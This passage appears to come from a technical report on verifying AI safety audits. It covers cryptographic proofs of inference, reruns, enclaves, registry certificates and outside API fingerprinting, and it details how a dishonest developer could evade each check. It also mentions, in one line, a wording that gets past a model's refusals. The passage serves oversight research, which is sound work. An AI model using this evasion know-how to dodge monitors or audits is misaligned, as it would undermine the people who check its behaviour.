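The time for a single FlashProve proof comes from *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a rival method that shares the model's name. These systems run on different hardware and prove different things, so the table is not a ranking. Faster systems may exist. Attestable reports 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100 chip, but according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company labels this an alpha result and has not published its code.

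FlashProve would already be affordable for the invented audit. If each request and its answer fit into 1,024 tokens, one H100 could prove all 10,000 in about 26 hours, which would cost about $80 at $3 an hour. The proofs would fill 188 gigabytes. Checking a proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on a single thread, so a computer with enough memory could check 24 proofs at a time, one per thread, and finish in about two and a half hours.

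In Anthropic's measurements, FlashProve takes about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a widely used program, to read the same text, and 94 times as much under the heaviest load. A commercial service that proved every answer this way would need some 70 to 90 additional GPUs for each one it now uses to read prompts. Solberg reports a lower ratio for Sable, 41 to 50, but the baseline is Solberg's own software for running the model, which takes 2.7 times as long as a common alternative to read a large batch of prompts. Against that alternative, Sable's ratio would probably exceed 100.

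In May 2026, before FlashProve appeared, *AViD Workshop 2026* described real-time proofs for the most powerful models as increasingly plausible in the coming years. Progress since then supports that view, although a window of 1,024 tokens is too short for models that reason at length. Sable can handle 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds. At that rate, the auditor's minimum of 3,000 clean answers would take one GPU about two weeks.

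### A proof about a slightly different model

Computers round the numbers in an ordinary model after almost every step, and the rounding can differ from one run to the next. A proof needs an exact result, so FlashProve and Sable replace the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers. This version does not always choose the same words as the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B disagrees with the original on the most likely next token at 13.7 percent of positions in a standard text. For FlashProve, Solberg cites disagreement at 6.8 and 9.4 percent of positions in two sets of text.

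Small disagreements add up over a long answer. Ticong reports that when Anthropic scored 192 replies the model generated in the ordinary way, none matched the whole-number version's first choice at every position. A developer therefore can't run its usual model and prove the answers afterwards. It would have to audit the whole-number version and also serve it to customers.

The effect on quality may be acceptable. Two other models lost at most 1.7 percentage points on tests of general knowledge and school maths when Solberg converted them. But as with compressed models in enclaves, such tests provide little evidence of whether rare failures have become more common.

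Proofs also shift some trust from hardware to software. The FlashProve team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the protocol and a slow reference checker. The fast checker that people would use has no such guarantee, though it agreed with the slow one on every test proof. Help Net Security notes that the paper, the Lean version and the running code might not all describe the same system, so a person still has to compare them. The public code makes this comparison possible. FlashProve also leaves the model's architecture visible, and Anthropic warns that the time it takes to produce a proof might reveal something about the weights.

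### Running a sample again

Recomputation takes less computing power because it usually covers only some of the answers. The developer logs each request, each answer and the random numbers used, and publishes a hash of the log. The verifier then picks entries at random, and a trusted machine runs the committed model on them and compares the results with the log. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, network taps record the traffic so that the verifier doesn't have to trust the developer's log, and the reruns happen on machines with no outside connection. The proposal keeps zero-knowledge proofs as an option in case they become the better choice.

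Suppose 1 percent of the logged answers came from another model. Rerunning one randomly chosen answer misses them with probability 0.99, so *k* independent reruns catch at least one with probability 1 − 0.99<sup>*k*</sup>. For a 95 percent chance, *k* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, which rounds up to 299. That number is enough whether the log holds ten thousand answers or a billion.

A dishonest developer in the invented case would need to fake far fewer than 1 percent of the answers. If its model gave 12 harmful answers to 10,000 requests, it could replace six of them with refusals and report the other six. The 299 checks would then have only a 17 percent chance of finding a fake, and the auditor would need about 3,900 checks for a 95 percent chance. The auditor would do better to rerun all 10,000 requests, which would take one GPU less than an hour and a half at the speed measured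 in the Cambridge experiment. Sampling is more useful for a year of customers' conversations, because a developer that secretly uses a cheaper model saves little money unless it does so often.

The figure of 299 is correct only if a check always recognises a substituted answer. If it does so only half the time, the verifier needs 598 checks. False alarms are also a problem. If 1 in 100 honest answers fails its check, 299 checks will produce about three failures even when nobody has cheated.

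It also matters who picks the sample. If the developer's software derives it from a hash of the log, the developer can keep making trivial changes to the log until the sample misses all the fakes. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) presents a prototype that proves a few sampled parts of a calculation. In its largest test, it proved 5 of the 163 blocks of a model with 70 billion weights. According to Song, manipulating the prototype's choice of blocks takes 12.5 milliseconds unless the random numbers come from outside.

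A much larger sample can also defeat this trick. In Song's design, a cheat who fakes half the work has a 1 in 2<sup>105</sup> chance of passing all 105 checks. Even after 2<sup>64</sup> attempts, the chance that any of them succeeds is about 1 in 2<sup>41</sup>. An auditor who announces a random number after receiving the hash of the log needs far fewer checks.

Unlike a proof, a rerun requires someone other than the developer to control a machine that holds the weights. The developer could send the weights to an enclave, but then the verifier has to trust hardware again. It could also send them to a data centre that both sides guard, but both would still have to trust the chips.

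### Why honest reruns disagree

Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits might add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, then 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01.

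GPUs split long sums into parts and add the parts in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at once. The order can slightly change the result, and when two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, that tiny difference can decide between them. Every later token depends on that choice, so two runs can produce different text even if nobody cheated. In models that send each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts, a tiny difference can also change which experts the token goes to.

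Verifiers therefore usually feed the logged answer into the model instead of generating it again. At each position, they check whether the model could have produced the next logged token, or whether its internal values are close to the recorded ones. This way, one early disagreement doesn't affect the rest of the comparison. It is also faster, because a model can process many tokens at once but has to generate them one by one.

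Researchers set the tolerance by running the original model on different machines and recording how much the results differ. They then run likely cheats, such as a smaller or compressed model, and look for a limit that separates the two sets of results. *TOPLOC* does this with a fingerprint of the model's internal values that uses 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In its tests on several types of GPU, it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. DiFR gives the original run and the rerun the same random numbers. According to Song, it distinguishes a model compressed to 4 bits from the original with an AUROC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect.

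Engineers could instead force every machine to add numbers in the same order. Song reports that Verde, which does this, slows a single GPU by 58 to 98 percent.

Even with these tolerances, an auditor can catch refusals substituted for harmful answers relatively easily. If the auditor has fixed the random numbers, a faked refusal differs from the real answer by whole sentences, far more than rounding can usually explain. The exceptions would be requests that the model was almost equally likely to refuse or answer.

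### What a cheat can hide in the tolerance

FlashProve-Next, Song's prototype from November 2026, has the most detailed published error rates. It lets a model run on ordinary software with ordinary rounding and records the inputs and outputs of individual operations. It then recalculates random pieces from their recorded inputs and proves in zero knowledge that the results are close enough to the recorded outputs. Each check covers only one operation, so rounding errors can't build up over many layers.

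Song tested these checks on five models with up to 30 billion weights. None of the 1,846,272 blocks from honest runs failed. If the blocks were independent, the 95% upper bound on the false alarm rate would be about 1.6 per million. At that rate, an audit with 10,000 answers and 315 checks per answer could still have about five false alarms. In a separate trial with a small model, the prototype accepted the one honest run and rejected all 13 attacks, including compressed weights and a changed hidden instruction.

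The check missed subtler changes more often. When Song sent a single token through the wrong expert, the check detected it in only 11.5 percent of cases for one model and 38 percent for another, largely because the right and wrong experts were often tied. A cheat can also skip the parts of a long text to which the model pays least attention, because this changes the result by no more than rounding does. In Song's tests, this saved 12–15 percent of the computation with texts of about 4,000 tokens and 34–55 percent with texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. Recording one more number per operation reduced the savings to 6–8 percent for the shorter texts and 19–37 percent for the longer ones.

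The default settings are looser still, guaranteeing detection only if at least half of the computation, or half of the words, is wrong. Song chose them to catch a provider that uses a cheaper model for a whole answer. They would not suit an auditor worried about a few altered words. Lowering the threshold to a tenth requires 2,073 checks instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much computation for the proof. Even with 315 checks, proving one short answer took about 1,000 times as long as generating it. A newer version of the prototype with 153 checks, which gives a weaker guarantee, still took about 100 times as long, so Song suggests that a service prove only about 1 in 100 answers, chosen at random.

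*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a check that requires much less computation. The developer commits to all the internal values of a run, then reveals only those along a random path through the model, together with the weights that connect them. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the check takes 12.4 milliseconds. Because one path covers a tiny part of the calculation, the method works best for detecting the substitution of a different model, which would make almost all the values wrong. Each check also reveals some of the model's weights to the verifier.

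### Checking how a developer trained a model

Recomputation can also test claims about training, such as a developer's claim that it trained its model on a certain set of safety examples. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed the best-known early scheme in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). Like the later protocol for proving training data, it relies on copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier repeats the training steps between some of the copies and checks that the resulting weights are close to the saved ones. The idea was that faking such a record would take at least as much work as training the model.

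Other researchers soon found forgeries that required less computation. One method was to invent a series of copies that led to the desired weights, then alter the training data very slightly so that each repeated step ended within the verifier's tolerance of the next copy. Forgers could also exploit the original scheme's predictable choice of checks. It checked the steps that changed the weights most, so a forger could make those steps genuine and fake the others. Schemes for proving which data a developer used face similar problems.

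*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that closes some of these gaps for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model. The customer supplies the data and keeps a hash of it, so the company can't alter the examples unnoticed. The company publishes a hash of the original model. During training, AFTUNE divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model and a few training steps. It saves the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends their hashes to the customer. The customer chooses which blocks to check only after training. An enclave then loads one block at a time, repeats its calculations and compares the results with the saved numbers.

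Because a block is small, an enclave on an ordinary processor can handle it even if the whole model would not fit. Saving and hashing the numbers slowed training by 11 to 28 percent for a model with 14 billion weights and by 18 to 36 percent for one with 8 billion, depending on block size. Checking a block took between 21 seconds and about two minutes. Storage is a bigger problem, since training on just 2,048 examples produced between 131 and 304 gigabytes of records.

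The chance of catching a cheat depends on how many blocks the cheat has to touch. Jin and colleagues calculated it for the model with 8 billion weights:

| What the company does | Share of blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half of the training steps | 5 percent | 99.3 percent |
| Replaces 10 percent of the examples | 20 percent | 35.9 percent |
| Replaces 10 percent of the examples | 10 percent of the blocks that read the data | 97.8 percent |
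| Uses a different model for one step | 20 percent | 87.3 percent |
| Changes 10 percent of the weights at one step | 50 percent | 50 percent |

AFTUNE is therefore good at catching a company that saves money by doing less work, but much worse at catching someone who deliberately plants a small flaw, which would probably worry a government or a hospital more. Checking every block would remove this weakness but take much more computation.

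AFTUNE can check a model's answers in the same way, but Jin and colleagues found that this check is weaker at bfloat16, a common precision that stores each number in 16 bits. Rounding differences in honest runs were often as large as the changes to the model's internal values that an attacker needed to alter its output. With 32 bits, the rounding differences were a thousand to ten thousand times smaller, and the attacks stood out. Jin and colleagues add that a company answering customers live would rarely have time to calculate such changes. A developer running an audit overnight would have time, so an auditor should insist on 32 bits.

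AFTUNE also requires trust in hardware because an enclave does the checking. A company that extracted the enclave's signing key could approve its own work.

Zero-knowledge proofs of training would avoid this, but they are at an earlier stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports taking 15.7 to 130.6 seconds to prove the main calculations for 512 tokens, for models with 0.125 to 13 billion weights. Large models train on trillions of tokens. At the slower rate, the same equipment would need about 8,000 years to prove a run of one trillion. For now, such proofs can serve only as spot checks.

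### Choosing between the methods

| | Secure enclave | Zero-knowledge proof | Recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier has to trust | The chip maker and whoever guards the machine | The cryptography, the checking software and whoever vouches for the commitment | The machines that do the rerun and the completeness of the log |
| What stays secret | Weights and requests, if the hardware holds | The weights, but the developer sees the requests | Nothing from the machine that does the rerun |
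| Extra cost | Typically a loss of 1 to 39 percent in speed | About 72 to 94 times the normal GPU time | The reruns, plus logging, which slowed training by 11 to 36 percent in AFTUNE's tests on language models |
| Largest model shown | 397 billion weights, in a speed test | 400 billion, in a whole-number version | 30 billion, in Song's tests, though size is no obstacle in principle |

Proofs come closest to replacing trust in hardware, but only enclaves hide the auditor's requests from the developer at a practical speed. An auditor could combine the two by running the test in an enclave that publishes a hash of all the requests and answers. The auditor would then reveal a random 1,000 of the 10,000 requests, and the developer would have to prove the answers to those. At FlashProve's speed, proving them would take less than three hours on one GPU.

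If the developer had broken into the enclave and replaced six harmful answers with refusals, the proofs would have a 47 percent chance of exposing at least one replacement. The auditor could no longer use a tenth of the secret requests in future tests, and the enclave would have to run the whole-number version of the model.

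## How can anyone know that the audited model is the one in use?

An auditor can use an enclave, a proof or a rerun to tie the 10,000 test answers to one set of weights. But a hospital that buys the product a month later gets its answers from the developer's ordinary servers, which may be running something else. The developer may have retrained the model, changed its instructions or filter, or compressed it to save memory, or may send some requests to a smaller model when the main one is busy.

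A verifier could compare the hash of the weights in use with the hash in the audit report. This would reveal only some of the differences between the audited model and the one in use.

| What differs from the audit | Possible effect in the invented case | Would comparing hashes of the weights reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer retrained the model slightly | Failures rise from 0.6 to 3 in 1,000 | Yes |
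| The developer compressed the model | Rare failures become more or less common | Yes, unless the server compresses the weights after hashing them |
| The developer changed the standing instructions | The model becomes more willing to help with attacks | No |
| The developer loosened the filter | A filter that stops 90 percent of harmful answers instead of 97 lets through over three times as many | No |
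| A tenth of requests go to a smaller model that fails once in 100 | The overall rate rises to about 1.5 in 1,000 | Only if every answer comes with a hash |
| The auditor gets special treatment | The report describes a product that customers can't use | Only if customers get hashes too, and the weights differ |

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three unannounced changes in 2025 to the standing instructions of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two and a faulty update for the third. If only the instructions changed, a hash of Grok's weights would have stayed the same throughout.

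### Certificates for audited systems

Reuel and colleagues outline a scheme that covers the whole pipeline: the model and the steps that prepare each request and process each answer. The developer loads the pipeline into a group of enclaves, where the auditor tests it. The enclaves then produce a certificate that identifies the tested pipeline, and the auditor or developer enters the certificate in a public registry. Users can request a certificate with each answer and compare it with the registered one. If the developer has loosened the filter since the audit, the two won't match. *Attestable Audits* describes a more detailed design of this kind, which uses signed answers.

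The scheme's main difficulty is that developers may change their systems more often than anyone audits them. If an audit takes three months and the developer updates the product every week, the certificate will be out of date before the audit ends. The developer could rerun the auditor's test automatically on each new version, which takes little computing time. But repeated testing makes it more likely that a bad version will pass by chance. A model that fails on average 12 times in 10,000 requests has only a 0.8 percent chance of failing four times or fewer in one test. If the developer submits 52 such versions in a year, the chance that at least one passes is about 33 percent. The registry should therefore list failed tests as well as passes. Reuel and colleagues consider it an open question what a registry should record and how to verify the entries.

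They also expected the cost of running everything in enclaves to limit the scheme to a few critical systems. Protected GPUs have since made this less of a concern. The larger obstacle is probably that every server that answers customers would need suitable hardware. A developer could instead keep its ordinary servers and have an enclave recheck samples of their work, as in the system by Jin and colleagues, but samples can miss small changes.

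Most users will never read a certificate, but software could check it for them. Reuel and colleagues point to web browsers, which check a site's security certificate automatically and warn the user only if something is wrong. The software doesn't need to check every answer. Suppose 1 percent of a service's million daily answers come from an unaudited system. If customers' software checked a random 1 in 1,000 answers, it would find about ten mismatches a day. This works only if the developer can't predict which answers the software will check. Someone other than the developer should also supply the software, since a developer's own app could display a reassuring symbol whether or not the certificate is valid.

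### Comparing two interfaces from outside

Outsiders can also test whether two interfaces serve the same model without any certificates, because language models tend to favor certain answers even in trivial choices. Suppose the audited model, asked 1,000 times to pick a random number from 1 to 10, picked 7 in 600 cases, and the public product picks it in 15 of 50. A chi-squared test compares the counts of 7s and other numbers from each interface with the counts expected if both picked 7 at the same rate. It adds up (observed − expected)<sup>2</sup> / expected over all four counts, which gives about 17.7 here. If the rates were the same, a difference at least this large would occur only about 3 times in 100,000.

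Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, turn this idea into a full test for resellers of AI models. They put five multiple-choice questions to the suspect interface 50 times each and compare the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted one. Each question gives a p-value, the probability of so large a difference if the two interfaces behave identically. They combine the five values with the formula

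*T* = (1/5) × Σ tan[π(1/2 − *p*<sub>*j*</sub>)]

which gives a lot of weight to a single clear difference. If one question has a p-value of 0.001 and the other four have 0.5, the combined p-value is still about 0.005. A plain average of the five would have hidden the difference.

Miao and colleagues tried the test on 16 models, replacing each one in turn with each of the others. They report detailed results for four claimed models. With 250 requests, the test gave the right verdict more than 99.5 percent of the time for all four. Auditing one of these models costs between $0.003 and $0.048, plus a one-time cost of up to $0.96 to collect the stored answers.

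A provider that substitutes another model only some of the time is harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, sends 200 varied requests and runs the claimed model locally to measure how unlikely each answer is under that model. Honest providers may use different settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are. These differences tend to shift the scores of all the answers together, so the method first adjusts for a common shift and then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too unlikely. On 26 honest interfaces, it raised false alarms in at most 6.9 percent of simulated audits. When another model wrote 10 percent of the answers, the method detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposed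 an earlier test for compressed, fine-tuned and replaced models. In TokenRhythm's comparison, that test never detected a 10 percent substitution, although TokenRhythm chose the conditions.

Word probabilities allow a cheaper and more sensitive check. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" every hour, ask for one token in reply and record the probabilities of the most likely tokens. They compare the averages from one day with those from the next. In experiments with five small models, this could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. At the prices they used, checking one interface every hour costs $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that rely on text. However, only 23 percent of the interfaces they could reach on a large marketplace supplied the probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that works without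 them. It searches for requests where two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change to the model can noticeably change how often each appears.

Chauvin's team monitored 189 interfaces from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which users might have expected to stay the same. None of the providers they asked confirmed a change. Two declined to give details and two didn't reply. The method can't distinguish new weights from new chips or software, so the changes may have been harmless.

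### What defeats these tests

Tests that only read a model's text often fail to detect that it has been compressed. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained software to tell the answers of four models from those of their compressed versions, and it did no better than chance. Substitution is also harder to detect when a provider mixes answers from the compressed and original models. A standard statistical test could detect some compressed models when they wrote all the answers, but it did no better than chance when they wrote 20 percent.

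A provider that recognises the test can send those requests to the genuine model. Miao and colleagues' five questions are easy to recognise, which the researchers describe as an unsolved problem. An auditor can make a test harder to recognise by varying the requests and sending them from many ordinary accounts, but then needs more requests. Providers can also withhold information. Chauvin and colleagues report that in September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for some models on the marketplace, which blocked the researchers' one-token requests there but not on OpenAI's own interface.

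The most worrying gap for an auditor is in detecting small updates. With users' ordinary settings, *API-TAIL* never detected the change when the previous version of a Qwen model, served by its own developer, wrote 10 percent of the answers. When the previous version wrote 25 percent, the test detected the change only 7 percent of the time.

The tests can also be too sensitive. When Miao and colleagues told an unchanged DeepSeek model to answer in lowercase or in a particular format, their test rejected it at least 99 percent of the time. Such a rejection would be unfair evidence of fraud against a reseller, but it is more useful to an auditor who wants to know about any change to the product, since a new standing instruction may affect its safety.

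A difference in habits doesn't show whether the failure rate has changed. An update could make the invented model five times as likely to help with attacks without changing its favourite number. For the usual 80 percent chance of directly detecting a rise from 0.6 to 3 harmful answers in 1,000, the auditor would need to send about 4,900 requests to each version. The auditor could sensibly run the habit test every day and the full failure-rate test whenever something seems to have changed.

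### How a developer can fool the auditor

A developer that recognises the auditor's requests can change its answers to them while still treating customers as before. Researchers have studied this mainly for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and for the fairness gap between two groups' approval rates.

A provider may need to change only a few of its system's decisions to hide an unfair gap from an auditor. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) shows that the minimum number of changes grows with the unfairness to be hidden and with the size of the smallest group in the test. Suppose an auditor submits applications from 900 men and 100 women, and the system approves 30 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women. The provider can hide the gap by approving ten more women, while closing it by rejecting men would take 90 changes.

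The paper's remedy is to include canaries, which are requests for which the auditor already has an independent answer, for example from the provider's public interface. If 50 of the 100 women's applications are randomly chosen as canaries and the provider can't tell which, a provider that changes ten answers has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of avoiding every canary. This works best if the system always gives the same answer to the same input. Language models answer partly at random, so an auditor would have to compare rates over many requests.

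An auditor can also judge whether the answers look like those of a competent system. However, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that a platform can pass this test if it knows what the auditor considers plausible. If the auditor accepts any set of answers that is both fair and plausible, and at least one such set exists, the platform can submit it whatever it does for its customers. The proof assumes the worst case for the auditor, in which the platform receives all the requests together and recognises them.

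The auditor therefore needs private knowledge, such as a secret set of cases with known correct answers. In experiments with census records and celebrity photographs, platforms could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. Larger secret sets, of up to 5,000 cases, reduced the hidden difference almost to zero when the task was to recognise a smile, but some unfairness stayed hidden on the other tasks. Honest systems make more mistakes on hard tasks, so the auditor has to tolerate more wrong answers, and a dishonest platform can hide altered answers among them. Access to the model's internal activity may help to reveal altered answers, but it gave only modest accuracy in the experiment by Goyal, Cen and Ho.

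Even if the developer answers honestly during the audit, it can switch models afterwards. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, assume that the new model must repeat its predecessor's answers to the auditor's requests but may be any function at all on other inputs. Let *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> be the shares of each group's possible inputs that the auditor has tried. They prove that the fairness gaps of the models the developer could switch to span a range of

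2 − (*s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub>)

If the auditor has tried 10 percent of each group's inputs, the range is 1.8 out of a possible 2. For the other 90 percent, the new model could approve everyone in one group and reject everyone in the other, or the reverse. The formula depends only on how many inputs the auditor tried in each group, so choosing them strategically works no better than choosing them at random.

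The theorem covers yes-or-no systems with a finite number of inputs. It doesn't apply to models that can produce only simple patterns of answers, and in the experiments simple models left much less room for manipulation on the two larger datasets. But large language models are very flexible and have a practically unlimited number of possible inputs, so a fixed set of 10,000 requests constrains very little how a replacement model could answer other requests. The auditor can avoid this problem by continuing to send new random requests that look like customers' requests, because the developer can't prepare a model for requests it hasn't seen.

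A developer can also mislead an auditor even if it serves exactly the model it submitted. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) considers developers that train many models and disclose only the most favourable one. Nobody has edited the weights, so an auditor who repeats the training with the same code and data will find nothing wrong. The paper suggests that developers register in advance how they will choose a model, so that an auditor with the code and data can check whether they followed the plan.

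### What developers have built

According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic publicly promised to build a "prototype of provable inference", which would tie a model's outputs to a specific set of weights. FlashProve is such a prototype, but it doesn't yet let Claude's customers check which model they are getting. The workshop report adds that developers also have a reason to want such proofs, which could reveal tampering by insiders. To catch an incident like Grok's, the proof would have to cover the model's standing instructions as well as its weights.

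Apple has gone further with Private Cloud Compute, a system announced in 2024 that handles AI requests too demanding for its own devices, such as the iPhone. The phone sends data only to servers whose attestation matches software in a public log, and Apple publishes that software for researchers to inspect. Users don't have to do anything, which is what Reuel and colleagues want from certificates. But Apple built the system to protect privacy. A match shows that a request went to a server running published software, not that an auditor has tested how the model behaves, and users still have to trust Apple's hardware.

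*Beyond Training* found that the large commercial services don't document any way for customers to get attested answers, so a hospital that uses one has to rely on the developer's word and on outside tests.

### When should an audit expire?

Brundage and colleagues propose combining three kinds of review to notice when the conditions behind a finding no longer hold: occasional deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as how a company is run; reviews after events such as a new release or a serious incident; and constant automated monitoring of a product's behaviour and settings.

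For the 1-in-1,000 claim, the rules might look like this:

| Change | What happens to the finding |
|---|---|
| New weights, or the same weights at lower precision | It lapses until the new version passes the full test |
| New standing instructions or tools | It lapses for the product until the test is repeated with them |
| Looser filter | The finding about the model stands, but any finding about the filtered product lapses |
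| Requests routed to another model | It no longer covers those requests |
| New chips or serving software | It stands if a quick comparison and a smaller retest show no change |
| Users begin to ask for different things | The auditor reviews whether the test requests are still typical |

Strict rules could discourage developers from fixing problems. If someone discovers a wording that gets past the model's refusals, the developer should be able to block it the same day without losing its certificate. The registry could mark the new version as provisional and allow a week for a retest. The developer would have to show that the change only blocks more requests, which would rarely be possible for an update to the weights.

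Constant monitoring also needs a way to limit false alarms. A daily test at the usual 5 percent level would raise about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing had changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses e-values, which let evidence build up over time. In the simplest version, a running score starts at 1, and each day's results multiply it by a number that averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. The chance that the score ever reaches 20 without a real change is at most 5 percent, however long the monitoring continues. Chauvin and colleagues instead used a very strict threshold and found 0.86 suspected changes per interface per year. Full retests at that rate would be affordable, but a strict threshold misses smaller changes.

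Reuel and colleagues list as an open question how a regulator could make sure that a model in use has its safety filters attached. A certificate for the whole pipeline could show that the filter's software was loaded. It would also have to cover the filter's settings, and somebody would have to read the code to confirm that a blocked answer can't reach the customer by another route. Developers may exempt some customers, such as security companies, from certain filters, so the certificate should state which customers it covers.

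An auditor can check from outside whether the filter is still on by sending requests that it blocked during the audit but that the model would otherwise answer. To find these requests, the auditor needs a period of testing with the filter off. If the developer later switches the filter off for everyone, a handful of these requests sent from ordinary accounts should reveal it. If the filter is off for a random 1 percent of requests, the auditor needs to send about 300 for a 95 percent chance of noticing. The developer could still pass by training the filter to recognise those requests, so the auditor has to keep finding new ones.
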